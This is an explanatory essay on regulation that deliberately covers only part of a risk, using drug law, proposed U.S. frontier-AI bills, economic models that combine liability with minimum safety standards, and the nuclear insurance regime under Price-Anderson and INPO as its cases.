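# Regulation that deliberately covers only part of a risk

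## What it means to regulate only part of a risk

Partial regulation covers one part of a risk and leaves the rest to others. In American drug law, for example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medicine and for which uses, but doctors may then generally prescribe it for other uses. *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (Bodie, 2021) traces this split to the drug statute, which gives the FDA no authority over the practice of medicine; states and medical associations generally regulate that. Similar splits exist in banking, nuclear power, chemicals and building safety, and members of Congress are now drafting them for artificial intelligence.

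A partial rule is a rule whose makers knowingly address one portion of a risk and expect others to deal with the rest, called the remaining risk. The holder of the remaining risk is the party they expect to control it or pay for it, which may be a court, an insurer, an industry body, a professional, another regulator or the user of the product. A gap is any portion of a risk that nobody in fact controls, even if somebody was supposed to.

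### Three tests

Many rules fall short of the danger they address without being partial in this sense. A rule qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. Its makers intended the limit.
2. They expected some other party to hold the remaining risk.
3. They stated that expectation, or the record of how they made the rule shows it.

Drug law passes. Congress confined the FDA to products and their makers, and each state regulates its own doctors and pharmacists. The understanding is also in print: in the FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*, a page for patients, the agency states that doctors may generally prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use when they judge it medically appropriate. (The FDA did not write the statute, so this is evidence of a settled understanding and not of what Congress had in mind.)

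The evidence must show that the omission was deliberate, because after a disaster any official whose rule missed the cause can claim to have left that cause to the courts or the insurers.

Current bills on frontier AI show what the evidence can look like. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so drafters usually substitute the amount of computation used to train the model, and sometimes add the company's revenue. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The sponsors explain in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) that the bill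 displaces state law only for the governance functions it takes over. Its savings clauses, which list the laws it leaves in force, cover generally applicable law, rules for the businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and state purchasing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

That is good evidence that the limit was intended. It is weaker evidence that anyone expects the states to act, since permitting them to act is different from counting on them to do so. The states at least want to act. According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, the National Governors Association proposed in November 2026 that the federal government oversee national and international risks while states govern how people use AI in areas the states already oversee.

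### Six ways of being partial

A rule can stop short along at least six dimensions.

- How much precaution it demands. Under the Clean Air Act the federal government sets minimum air quality standards and states may set stricter ones, an example that appears in the Center for Progressive Reform's *CPR Scholar Authors Discuss Their New Books on Federal Preemption*.
- Which hazards it names. California's SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks from frontier AI, while Colorado's AI Act of 2024, since replaced, addressed biased automated decisions; the contrast comes from Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*.
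- Which firms it covers. The FRONTIER Act would bind only developers above its computing threshold.
- Which stage it covers. Drug law governs the making and selling of a medicine and leaves prescribing to others.
- Which layer of the loss it covers. A law may make a firm insure its losses up to a fixed sum and leave losses above that sum to someone else, an approach familiar from nuclear power.
- Which task it keeps: setting goals, checking, or doing. Under a House draft of 2026, a federal office would license private auditors and the auditors would check the AI developers, as the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* sets out.

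The FRONTIER Act combines several of these limits by covering only one class of hazard, one class of firm and one stage. Its sponsor, Rep. Jay Obernolte, promotes this narrow scope, saying in his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that the bill focuses oversight on the largest developers and the most advanced models.

Regulation can give a firm latitude without dividing the task of controlling a risk. Carrigan and Harrington (2015), in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, describe performance regulation, in which the regulator sets a target and the firm chooses how to reach it. The firm still answers to the regulator for the whole target, so its choice of method does not shift any of the risk to anyone else. Mandatory disclosure, by contrast, leaves part of the risk with the public. A firm must publish information about its operations but need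 not act on it, and lawmakers rely on public scrutiny and customers to push the firm towards better conduct.

Where to draw the line is often contestable. Curl and Rozenshtein divide the AI industry into seven stages: chip makers, cloud companies, data suppliers, model developers, firms that build applications, platforms that carry them, and end users. A rule aimed near the chips is blunt because the same chip serves harmless and harmful purposes. A rule aimed near the users can be precise, but someone has to monitor a great many of them. Lawyers often assign responsibility to the "least-cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm most cheaply. This principle narrows the argument but doesn't settle it. In Curl and Rozenshtein's example, a chatbot gives plausible but false medical advice. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the application firm could have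 added warnings, the platform could have labelled the output, and the user could have checked it.

### Liability, moral hazard and preemption

When courts handle the remaining risk, they do so through liability, a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Liability compensates victims and deters harm, because a firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. But as Curl and Rozenshtein observe, victims bear the loss first and must then seek compensation through a process that may be slow, expensive and uncertain. People who cannot afford a lawyer may get nothing, and so may large groups whose members each lose too little to justify a suit. Payment is also a poor substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible.

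When an insurer or a government holds the remaining risk, the usual worry is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. A driver with full theft insurance has less reason to lock the car. A party that agrees to pay for losses from the remaining risk can therefore increase that risk, unless it monitors the people it covers or leaves them with some of the loss.

In a federal system, whether the holder may act at all also depends on preemption, the overriding of state law by national law. Floor preemption overrides only state laws weaker than the national one, while ceiling preemption overrides stricter ones as well. Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argues that the two differ in kind. Under a floor, state regulators and courts can each add to national regulation. A ceiling, which he calls a "unitary federal choice", shuts out the state regulators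 and also the courts, which have their own incentives and ways of extracting information. Supporters of ceilings reply that they want this exclusion because a manufacturer can plan around one known standard. Buzbee responds that agencies and legislatures are prone to act on old information, revise slowly, and come under the influence of the industries they regulate. If one institution makes the only decision, nobody else can correct it. Ceilings have been far less common than floors (Buzbee 2009).

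A floor therefore makes a rule partial in how much precaution it requires, provided that its makers count on someone to go beyond it. A ceiling fits a partial rule only if it applies just to what the national rule covers, because otherwise it bars the parties who might address the rest of the risk from doing so. The FRONTIER Act has moved between these designs. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November 2026 Trahan released a summary of a revision that would let more protective state laws stand, though Broadband Breakfast reported at the end of that month that the full text was not yet public.

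### What does not count

An accidental omission can produce the same text as a partial rule. Curl and Rozenshtein complain that the press describes laws on entirely different harms as landmark "AI legislation", and that lawmakers may conclude that one such law is enough. A ban on biased hiring software is a partial rule if the legislature expects another regulator to handle catastrophic risk, but it leaves that risk uncovered by mistake if the legislature believes the ban has dealt with AI.

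Weak enforcement differs from partial regulation because the neglected conduct still breaks a rule. This is true even when a regulator deliberately sends its inspectors to firms with bad records and visits the others less. A factory that dumps waste while no inspector is looking has broken a law that covers it, whereas a doctor who prescribes ketamine, an approved anaesthetic, for depression has generally broken no law. Carrigan and Harrington also treat the design of a rule and its enforcement as separate choices, though they note that both determine how strict the regime feels to a firm.

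Deregulation removes a rule without asking anyone else to take over, and in its most thorough form it also prevents others from regulating. *Null Preemption* (2010) points out that discussions of regulatory floors and ceilings both assume some federal standard. In null preemption, federal law overrides state law and puts no standard in its place. A proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws would have come close to this, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strike it from a budget bill.

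A legislature also does not regulate part of a risk if it delegates the whole task, as when an industry body writes the standards, inspects its members and disciplines them. The Great American AI Act, a House draft that provides for private auditors, would keep much of the task with the government. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license these auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations, and receive their reports. It could revoke a licence for a material failure of independence. Developers would also have direct duties, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists transparency, reporting of critical safety incidents and protection for whistleblowers among the draft's requirements.

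Dividing a risk also differs from defence in depth, the engineer's term for several safeguards against the same failure. A chemical plant may have a pressure alarm, a relief valve and a blast wall, so if the valve sticks, the wall is still there. When a risk is divided, each party guards a different portion, and if one fails there may be no backup. Liability can either back up the regulator or cover a different portion of the risk. A suit against a factory that ignored the safety standard addresses the same failure as the regulator, while a suit over harm the factory caused while complying covers a portion that the regulator left alone.

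### Two hard cases

Suppose that a senator will vote for a chemical safety bill only if it exempts the solvents that factories in her state produce, and the sponsors deliberately exempt them to win her vote. Whether the rule is partial in the sense used here depends on how the sponsors expected the risk from solvents to be handled. If the record shows that they were counting on state regulators or the courts, the rule qualifies, whatever their motive for the exemption. If they gave solvents no further thought, the rule is only a compromise.

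Sponsors who need votes have good reason to claim, even falsely, that another institution will handle the risk their bill leaves out. A floor speech promising that the courts will deal with solvents is easy to make. Better evidence comes from provisions that equip the institution for the job, such as a clause that preserves lawsuits, money for state inspectors, or a duty on firms to share their test results. Because legislators have many different motives, such provisions are also a safer guide than guesses about what they all privately thought.

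In the other hard case, lawmakers sincerely but wrongly expect someone else to handle the rest of the risk. They might limit a firm's duties because they expect insurers to inspect it and price the remaining risk, only for no insurer to offer a policy. This is still partial regulation, though it leaves a gap. Excluding such cases would make partial regulation successful by definition, because a rule would no longer count as partial if the expected party failed to appear. The Great American AI Act would risk such a gap because it depends on auditors whom the government would first have to find and license. The definition excludes a rule only if lawmakers knew that no such party existed or was likely to, because then they did not expect anyone to handle the rest of the risk, whatever they wrote.

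### Three claims

The case for partial rules rests largely on two claims. One is that they meet less resistance, because a narrow rule imposes costs on fewer firms and takes less power from other authorities. This is plausible, but a narrow bill can still meet strong opposition, as Utah's HB 286 did in 2026. The bill applied only to developers using more than 10^26 operations and put its heaviest duties on those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. It cleared a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable" bill, and that the bill died in the Senate. One bill proves little about the general tendency, and nobody can say how a broader version would have fared.

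The other argument for partial rules is that they keep authority from concentrating. Buzbee's argument for floors supports this, since several institutions can notice and correct an error that a single one would leave in place. But if the authority a regulator gives up passes to a few insurers or auditors, it may be at least as concentrated and harder for voters to influence.

The opposing argument is that partial rules leave gaps. Whoever is meant to handle the rest of the risk may be absent, unwilling or short of legal power, and firms may move their activity outside the rule's scope. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that where new firms can enter a market easily, rules that bind only the incumbents may push business towards less scrupulous providers. Gaps can also open over time. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the Great American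 AI Act would suspend some state authority for three years. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator who wrote HB 286, accepts a division in which the federal government handles catastrophic risks and the states handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) records his objection that three years is "a lifetime in AI", long enough for new risks to appear while the states cannot respond.

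## A minimum standard with liability above it

When a law sets only a minimum standard, liability is the usual candidate for pushing firms above it. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) considers a regulator that knows too little to work out how much precaution is worthwhile and require all of it. Liability alone also falls short in the model, because some victims never sue and some firms cannot pay. Shavell found that using both generally works better than using either alone, and that the best legal minimum is then usually lower than it would be without lawsuits.

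### Shavell's model

Each firm chooses how much to spend on care, x. As x rises, the probability of an accident, p(x), falls quickly at first and then more slowly. An accident causes harm h, which differs across firms. Each firm knows its own h, but the regulator knows only how many firms have each level of h.

The cost to society of one firm's activity is its spending on care plus the harm it can be expected to cause, x + p(x)h. This total is lowest where

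1 = −p′(x)h.

The left side is the cost of one more unit of care, and the right side is the expected harm that this unit prevents. The solution rises with h, so a more dangerous firm should take more care.

A regulator who cannot tell the firms apart has to set the same standard for all of them. The best uniform standard, s*, is the level of care ideal for a firm that poses average harm. It is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

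Liability makes better use of what firms know. A firm that expects to pay for accidents takes into account the harm h that its own accidents would do, so dangerous firms take more care than safe ones. But victims sue only with probability q, and a firm with assets of y can't pay more than y. The firm therefore chooses its level of care x to minimise x + p(x)·q·min{h, y}. If q is below 1 or y is below h, it expects to pay for only part of the harm and takes too little care.

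When both instruments apply, a firm takes the greater of the standard s and the level of care that liability would induce. If the regulator lowers the standard slightly, firms that already exceed it for fear of lawsuits don't change their level of care, and only firms exactly at the standard reduce theirs. The regulator can therefore fit the standard to those firms alone, and because they are the less dangerous ones, the best standard for them is below s*. The exception is when liability is so weak that the regulator does better to ignore it.

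### Three firms

Suppose p(x) = e^(−x), so each extra unit of care cuts the probability of an accident by about 63 per cent. Three equally common kinds of firm would cause harm of 10, 100 and 1,000 in an accident, measured in the same units as spending on care. Victims sue after half of all accidents (q = 0.5). The table gives each firm's spending on care and the average cost per firm, counting both care and expected harm.

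| | Harm 10 | Harm 100 | Harm 1,000 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal care | 2.30 | 4.61 | 6.91 | 5.61 |
| Regulation alone | 5.91 | 5.91 | 5.91 | 6.91 |
| Liability alone, ample assets | 1.61 | 3.91 | 6.21 | 5.91 |
| Both, ample assets | 2.30 | 3.91 | 6.21 | 5.81 |
| Liability alone, assets of 50 | 1.61 | 3.22 | 3.22 | 18.02 |
| Both, assets of 50 | 5.91 | 5.91 | 5.91 | 6.91 |

With regulation alone, the regulator sets the standard at 5.91, the natural logarithm of the average harm, 370. The safest firm then spends more than twice what it should. With liability alone, every firm acts as if an accident did half its true harm and spends 0.69 too little, but firms whose accidents would do more harm still spend more. The average cost is 5.91, which matches the standard only by coincidence.

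When the regulator can count on lawsuits, the best standard falls to 2.30. The two more dangerous firms spend more than that anyway, so the standard binds only the firm that could do the least damage, and 2.30 is the right level for it. In this model, then, the regulator controls the small risks and leaves the large ones to the courts. The average cost drops to 5.81, but most of the improvement over regulation alone comes from liability, and the standard saves only another 0.10.

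This arrangement stops working if no firm has more than 50 to lose. The firm that could cause harm of 1,000 then takes no more care than one that could cause 50, because it would pay the same damages. Under a standard of 2.30, it would spend 3.22 when it should spend 6.91. The regulator has to raise the standard for everyone, and once it reaches 5.91, liability gives no firm a reason to exceed it.

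Overestimating firms' assets raises costs much more than underestimating them. If the regulator sets the standard at 5.91 because it believes firms are poor, but they are rich, the average cost is 6.78 when it could have been 5.81. If it sets 2.30 because it believes firms are rich, but they have only 50, the average cost is 17.91 instead of 6.91. A regulator who is unsure whether firms could pay should therefore lean towards the stricter standard.

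In Shavell's example, firms would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Under regulation alone, the best standard requires $86.12 of care. When liability is added, the best standard drops to $70 if firms have $80,000 each in assets and victims sue 90 per cent of the time. That standard affects only firms that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. If firms have only $60,000 each and victims sue 50 per cent of the time, the best standard is $86.12 again.

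He also considers a case in which every accident does extra harm of $0, $10,000 or $20,000, and only the regulator knows which. Firms plan for the average, $10,000. For firms with assets of $80,000 and a 90 per cent chance of being sued, the best standard is $70 if the extra harm is $10,000 and $81 if it is $20,000. It is zero if there is no extra harm, since firms are then already too careful. A low minimum therefore suits familiar hazards better than new ones that firms underestimate.

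None of these figures includes the cost of running the two systems. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, a less technical companion to the model, treats this administrative cost separately. Administrative cost tends to favour liability, because courts act only after someone has suffered harm, while a regulator also has to check firms that never have an accident.

### Firms that cannot pay

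Economists call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it may be liable for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who risks causing $100,000 of harm. That person has the same reason to be careful as someone who risks causing $30,000 of harm.

Limited assets affect whether a company takes on a risky activity, as well as how much care it takes. In another of his examples, an electricity company with assets of a hundred million dollars may build a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions. It may do so even though the plant isn't worth the risk to society, because it would bear only a small part of the loss. A minimum standard can make the plant safer, but it does not correct the decision to build.

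Insurance could help, but a judgment-proof party has less reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses he would never have borne himself, so even a cautious person might decline. If he did buy a policy, he would take proper care only if the insurer could observe his precautions and price them. An insurer can easily check whether a company has installed a safety device, but it is much harder to check how well the company trains its operators.

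Governments can instead require insurance, or a minimum level of assets, as a condition of doing business. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such requirements can improve decisions about whether to take on a risky activity and how carefully to carry it out. But they can also shut out firms that have few assets but whose work is worth its risks.

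### Does the argument depend on a mistake by the courts?

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objects that Shavell's result depends on courts repeating an error they could correct. If victims sue after only half of all accidents, courts can award double damages. Each solvent firm then expects to pay for exactly the harm it causes and takes ideal care. In the three-firm example, the average cost falls to 5.61, and a minimum standard could only raise it.

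If all firms have the same assets, the fact that those assets are limited is not enough to justify using both a standard and liability. With corrected damages, every firm that could pay for the harm it might cause takes ideal care, and all the others take the same level of care, which is below their ideal. A standard below that level only burdens firms that were already taking ideal care. A standard above it binds every firm, so liability no longer affects how much care they take.

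Schmitz shows that differences in wealth among firms restore the case for using both. Suppose that half the firms of each kind have assets of 50, half have ample assets, and courts award double damages. Liability alone costs 11.76 on average, because the poor firms are careless, and regulation alone costs 6.91. Using both costs 6.73, with the standard set at 5.50. The standard controls the poor firms, and fear of lawsuits leads the richest and most dangerous firms to take more care than it requires. As in Shavell's model, the best standard is lower than it would be under regulation alone.

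This strengthens the argument, since firms clearly differ in wealth. Shavell's version may also hold in practice. To award the right multiple, courts would have to know how often victims fail to sue, and they would have to give those who do sue more than they lost. His original assumption is still correct where damages only compensate.

Schmitz adds that a regulator who could observe firms' wealth would do even better by imposing the standard only on poor firms, though he doubts that this would count as equal treatment. Utah's HB 286 did the reverse and put its heaviest duties on the AI developers with the most revenue. The two don't necessarily conflict, because Schmitz assumes that rich and poor firms are equally dangerous, while the bill's drafters may have thought that the largest developers were the most dangerous.

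### Uncertain courts

A minimum standard can also help when every firm is solvent and every victim sues. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, start from the fact that a firm often cannot predict how much care a court will require. They assume a negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it took less care than the court requires, and it learns how much care that is only after the accident. (Under strict liability, the rule in Shavell's main model, a firm pays for any accident it causes.)

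A firm that is unsure how much care a court will demand has a reason to take less care, because the court might be undemanding. It also has a reason to take more, because a little extra care reduces the chance that the court will find it negligent and make it pay for the whole accident. When the firm is very unsure, the first reason outweighs the second and it takes too little care. When it is only slightly unsure, the second outweighs the first and it takes too much. Kolstad and colleagues suggest genetic engineering as a field of great uncertainty, and car accidents as one of little.

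A minimum standard helps only if firms would otherwise take too little care. Firms assume that no court will demand less than the minimum, so they raise their estimate of what a court will demand and take more care than the minimum requires. The regulator should therefore set the minimum below the ideal level of care to bring firms up to that level. Where firms already take too much care, raising the minimum adds to the waste.

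Schmitz points out that the regulator in the model knows the ideal level of care and could simply require it, so the model does not explain why anyone should want lawsuits as well. The model is more useful as advice to a regulator in a country where people can already sue. There, a new technology is a better candidate for a minimum standard than a familiar one.

### Lenient regulators and strict judges

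Courts in the United States already treat safety standards as minimums. Most hold that breaking one without excuse is negligence in itself. Compliance is evidence of reasonable care, but a court can still find a firm negligent if it decides that a sensible firm would have done more. *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges* (De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, 2007) finds a similar pattern in most European legal systems and offers an explanation for it.

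They observe that a judgment-proof firm under a negligence rule often gains from a large violation but not from a small one. Take a firm that could cause harm of 100, has assets of 30 and knows that its victims will always sue. The court requires the ideal level of care, which costs 4.61. If the firm complies, it pays 4.61 and owes nothing after an accident. If it falls slightly short, it saves almost nothing on care and becomes liable for any accident. But if it cuts its spending on care to 3.40, its expected damages are only 1.00, because it cannot lose more than 30. Its total expected cost is then 4.40, so it chooses to be negligent.

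If a regulator sets a minimum of 4.2, the firm's cheapest remaining way to violate the court's standard costs 4.2 in care and 0.45 in expected damages, or 4.65 in total. Full compliance costs only 4.61, so the firm complies. The regulator therefore gets the ideal level of care by requiring less than that level. It doesn't need to know the ideal exactly, because any minimum from about 4.12 to 4.61 would have the same effect.

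The regulator can sometimes leave out categories of precaution too. On a ship, radar makes an accident less likely and lifeboats make it less deadly. An owner whose assets would not cover the loss of life has no financial reason to buy lifeboats, because they would not reduce what he pays. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci show that if the owner is not too poor, a rule requiring only lifeboats is enough. Once he has to buy them, going without radar saves him so little that he prefers to meet the court's standard on radar as well.

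This result goes further than Shavell's, in which firms still fall short of ideal care, but it requires more conditions. If firms differ in wealth and in the harm they could do, there may be no single minimum that works for all of them. Under strict liability, the method succeeds only if the firm's precautions make accidents less severe and the firm could pay for an accident after taking proper care. Firms can also profit from violations that do a little harm to each of a great many people, because such a firm may never be sued and a minimum standard aimed at gross carelessness will not stop it.

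*The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* (2019) considers accidents for which money cannot fully compensate, such as deaths and serious injuries, when potential victims can limit their own exposure. It finds that the best policy may, in this case too, combine regulation with liability and set the regulator's standard below the court's.

### When obeying the rule should reduce liability

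In the cases so far, liability has been too weak, or at least too erratic, and the regulator has made up for it. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, consider the damage liability does when it falls on the wrong firms. Suppose a company has a safe design for a nuclear plant, and further precautions would waste money. After an accident, a court might wrongly find the design unsafe and award damages. Because of this risk, some companies with safe designs will not build. This is a serious loss if the plant would have brought public benefits that the company could not charge for, such as cleaner air.

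A regulator can help by judging a company's design in advance and limiting the company's liability if the design passes. If regulators never passed an unsafe design, approval could end liability altogether. Because they do make mistakes, Schwartzstein and Shleifer would give approved firms immunity only if the activity would be worth having even from an unsafe firm that took no precautions. Otherwise, approved firms should still face damages, but smaller ones. Modest damages will discourage some of the unsafe firms approved by mistake without driving away the safe ones.

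Few activities pass the test for immunity from lawsuits. Aircraft maintenance, for example, would fail it. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that vaccines and treatments for the terminally ill might pass, because their benefits could be large even if the maker failed to warn of a side effect. They conclude that a regulator's approval should rarely block lawsuits entirely.

Their case for a discount is broader, but it holds only if regulators are good enough at telling which firms need further precautions. Whether regulators are better at this than courts matters instead when choosing between regulation alone and lawsuits alone. If both make the same errors, lawsuits alone work at least as well as regulation alone. Their model also leaves out firms that cannot pay full damages, so it is a poor guide to industries in which one accident could bankrupt a firm. In those industries, even a firm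 that loses in court pays only part of the damages, and a discount would weaken its incentives further.

### What the courts have to be able to do

A low minimum is safe only if lawsuits push firms above it. Victims of an industrial chemical, or of an AI system, must first be able to show whose product injured them. Shavell illustrates the difficulty with lung cancer, which could come from a patient's workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes. Harm may also appear only decades later. In the three-firm example, if victims sued after only one accident in ten, the best standard would return to 5.91 however rich the firms were.

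Liability also works only if defendants can pay, and the worst accidents are the most likely to cause harm that exceeds a firm's assets. Shavell mentions dam collapses, hotel fires, nuclear accidents and widely used drugs with harmful side effects. For risks like these, a legislature that wants to rely on liability has to require firms to hold insurance or minimum assets, or else set a stricter standard.

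Finally, courts must not treat compliance as a full defence. In 1987 Kolstad and colleagues wrote that no American court did so. But in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a medical device can block suits under state law, although it declined to extend this to prescription drugs the following year. In June 2026 it ruled seven to two in *Monsanto v. Durnell*, a case about the weedkiller Roundup. People can no longer sue under state law over a missing cancer warning if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registered the pesticide and approved its label without one, as Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*.

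Lawyers disagree about how broadly the decision applies. The law firm Dechert expects the reasoning to extend to other products governed by similar statutes, including over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods. Lawyers at the firm Wiley read the decision more narrowly in *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA’s Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026), stressing that the case concerned a warning that the EPA had assessed and found unnecessary.

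If a regulator has studied a precaution and rejected it, a court that defers to the decision may do little harm. But if the regulator set a low standard because it expected lawsuits to induce further precautions, immunity for compliant firms removes the reason for setting it low. In the three-firm example, all three firms would then spend exactly 2.30, and the average cost would rise from 5.81 to 39.30, almost all of it from accidents at the most dangerous firm. A legislature that grants such immunity would have to raise the standard to 5.91 at the same time.

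## Insurers and an industry body: the case of nuclear power

A serious reactor accident could cost more than the company that caused it is worth, so the threat of lawsuits gives a nuclear utility little reason to be safer than the law requires. The United States divides responsibility for safety and compensation among several parties. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses reactors, sets safety rules and inspects for compliance. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities founded in 1979 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, presses plants to run better than the rules require. Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers pay first for an accident, then the owners of all the country's large reactors, and Congress decides who pays for anything beyond that.

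### The regulator's share

The law requires the NRC to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety. The agency may demand more if the benefits exceed the costs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). After the Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011, the NRC ordered plants to prepare for floods and earthquakes worse than they were designed for. But its final rule of 2019 dropped a proposed requirement that emergency equipment withstand newly evaluated flood and earthquake risks, because a majority of the commissioners thought it would cost more than it was worth. Critics of nuclear power say the agency is reluctant to impose necessary but expensive rules, while the industry says its safety margins are already large.

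The financial side is plainly a partial rule in the sense used here, since the statute specifies who pays for losses up to a cap and leaves anything above it for Congress to decide later. The division between the NRC and INPO fits that definition less clearly, because the "adequate protection" standard dates from 1954, when nobody could have been counting on a body that the utilities set up 25 years later.

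A newer NRC rule fits the definition better. Since 2023, the emergency planning zone around a small reactor may end at the plant's boundary if the risk is low enough. The NRC explained that local response organisations would continue to protect the public even where it no longer required them to plan for a radiation emergency. This identifies who is to handle the remaining risk, but doesn't provide them with money or training.

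### How INPO works

INPO sends teams of experienced plant operators to inspect and grade each plant. It shares the grades with the industry's chief executives but not with the public. An executive with a bad plant is embarrassed in front of his peers, whose companies would share the bill if the plant failed. Confidentiality also encourages plant staff to be frank with the inspectors, but it prevents people who live near a plant from finding out its grade.

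INPO membership is voluntary on paper, but Jack Devanney, a nuclear power blogger with a low opinion of the NRC, points out that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site must carry at least $1.06 billion of property cover to pay for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. Only one company sells this cover, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that belongs to the utilities. INPO therefore owes much of its power over its members to a federal insurance rule.

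### A $20 billion accident

The property cover pays for damage to the plant, while Price–Anderson deals with harm to the public. If an accident at one large reactor did $20 billion of damage to the public, the cost would be divided as follows under the current limits.

| Who pays | Limit | Share of the bill | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurers of the site | $500 million | $0.50 billion | $0.50 billion |
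| Owners of all 95 reactors in the pool | $158.0 million per reactor | $15.01 billion | $15.51 billion |
| The same owners, through a 5 per cent surcharge | $7.9 million per reactor | $0.75 billion | $16.26 billion |
| Whoever Congress chooses | None set | $3.74 billion | $20.00 billion |

The pool has 95 members because it still includes a closed reactor, San Onofre 1 in California, as well as the 94 working ones. A table from the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, includes only the 94 (NEA, 2026). On that basis, Congress would have to provide about $3.9 billion.

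Collecting the shared charge would take more than six years because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year. Once payments passed 15 per cent of the funds, a federal court would also have to approve a plan that sets out which victims to pay first.

If an accident's damage exceeds the industry's liability limit, Congress has committed itself only to deciding whether more relief is needed. The Price-Anderson Act does not say where the money would come from, so victims of the worst accidents would depend on a future vote. Media reports put the damage to the public from Fukushima, where three reactors failed, at more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that if three reactors failed at one American site, the industry would owe at most $47.8 billion.

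Opponents of the Act call the cap a subsidy, because it spares the industry part of the cost of its worst accidents. Supporters answer that the Act assures victims of money they might get later, or never, under ordinary liability law. Both can be right. The pool makes far more money available than a suit against one owner would, because few utilities could pay $16 billion alone. But above the cap, liability gives the industry no more reason to prevent a $100 billion accident than a $20 billion one.

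Only the site insurance has ever had to pay. The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, out of $140 million available at the time, and no later accident has cost them as much. Nobody knows how readily the other owners would pay for an accident they had no part in. The pool of reactors whose owners would contribute has also shrunk. The U.S. Senate's 2005 *Senate Report 109-99* counted 103 reactors in the pool, each liable for up to $95.8 million. Adjustments for inflation have since raised the charge, but the pool loses a contribution each time a reactor leaves.

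### Why utilities watch one another

The shared charge gives a careless owner only a weak incentive to operate safely. If its only reactor fails, it pays $165.9 million, including the surcharge, or about 1 per cent of the total. The owner of a well-run reactor elsewhere pays the same amount. The careless owner also loses its plant, which is a serious deterrent, but it would lose the plant no matter who compensated the neighbours.

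The charge has more effect on everyone else. Suppose a badly run plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that uses up the whole charge (a figure chosen only for illustration), and that better management would halve it. The owner of any one reactor would save about $8,300 a year in expected payments, which would hardly cover the cost of sending an inspector. Together, the owners of all 95 would save nearly $790,000, so it is worth paying for a joint inspectorate even though none of them would inspect the plant alone.

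The shared charge cannot be the whole explanation. Congress introduced it in 1975, at $5 million a reactor, but the utilities did not set up INPO until after the accident at Three Mile Island. Devanney thinks the accident made them realise they had become one another's insurers. They also had reason to fear public hostility, which could cost the owner of a reactor worth billions much more than $165.9 million. After the Fukushima accident in Japan, governments in several countries slowed their plans for nuclear power, and American plants had to meet new requirements.

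### Did INPO make plants safer?

The fullest study, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, is named for this shared fate. Rees concluded from well over a hundred interviews that safety practices before 1979 were appalling and that INPO became a powerful force for change. Plants ran better afterwards. The average American reactor produced less than 60 per cent of its potential output around 1980, and has produced about 90 per cent since the early 2000s. Reliability overlaps with safety, since a sudden shutdown reduces output and also tests safety systems. But a plant can also raise its output for a while by postponing inspections and repairs.

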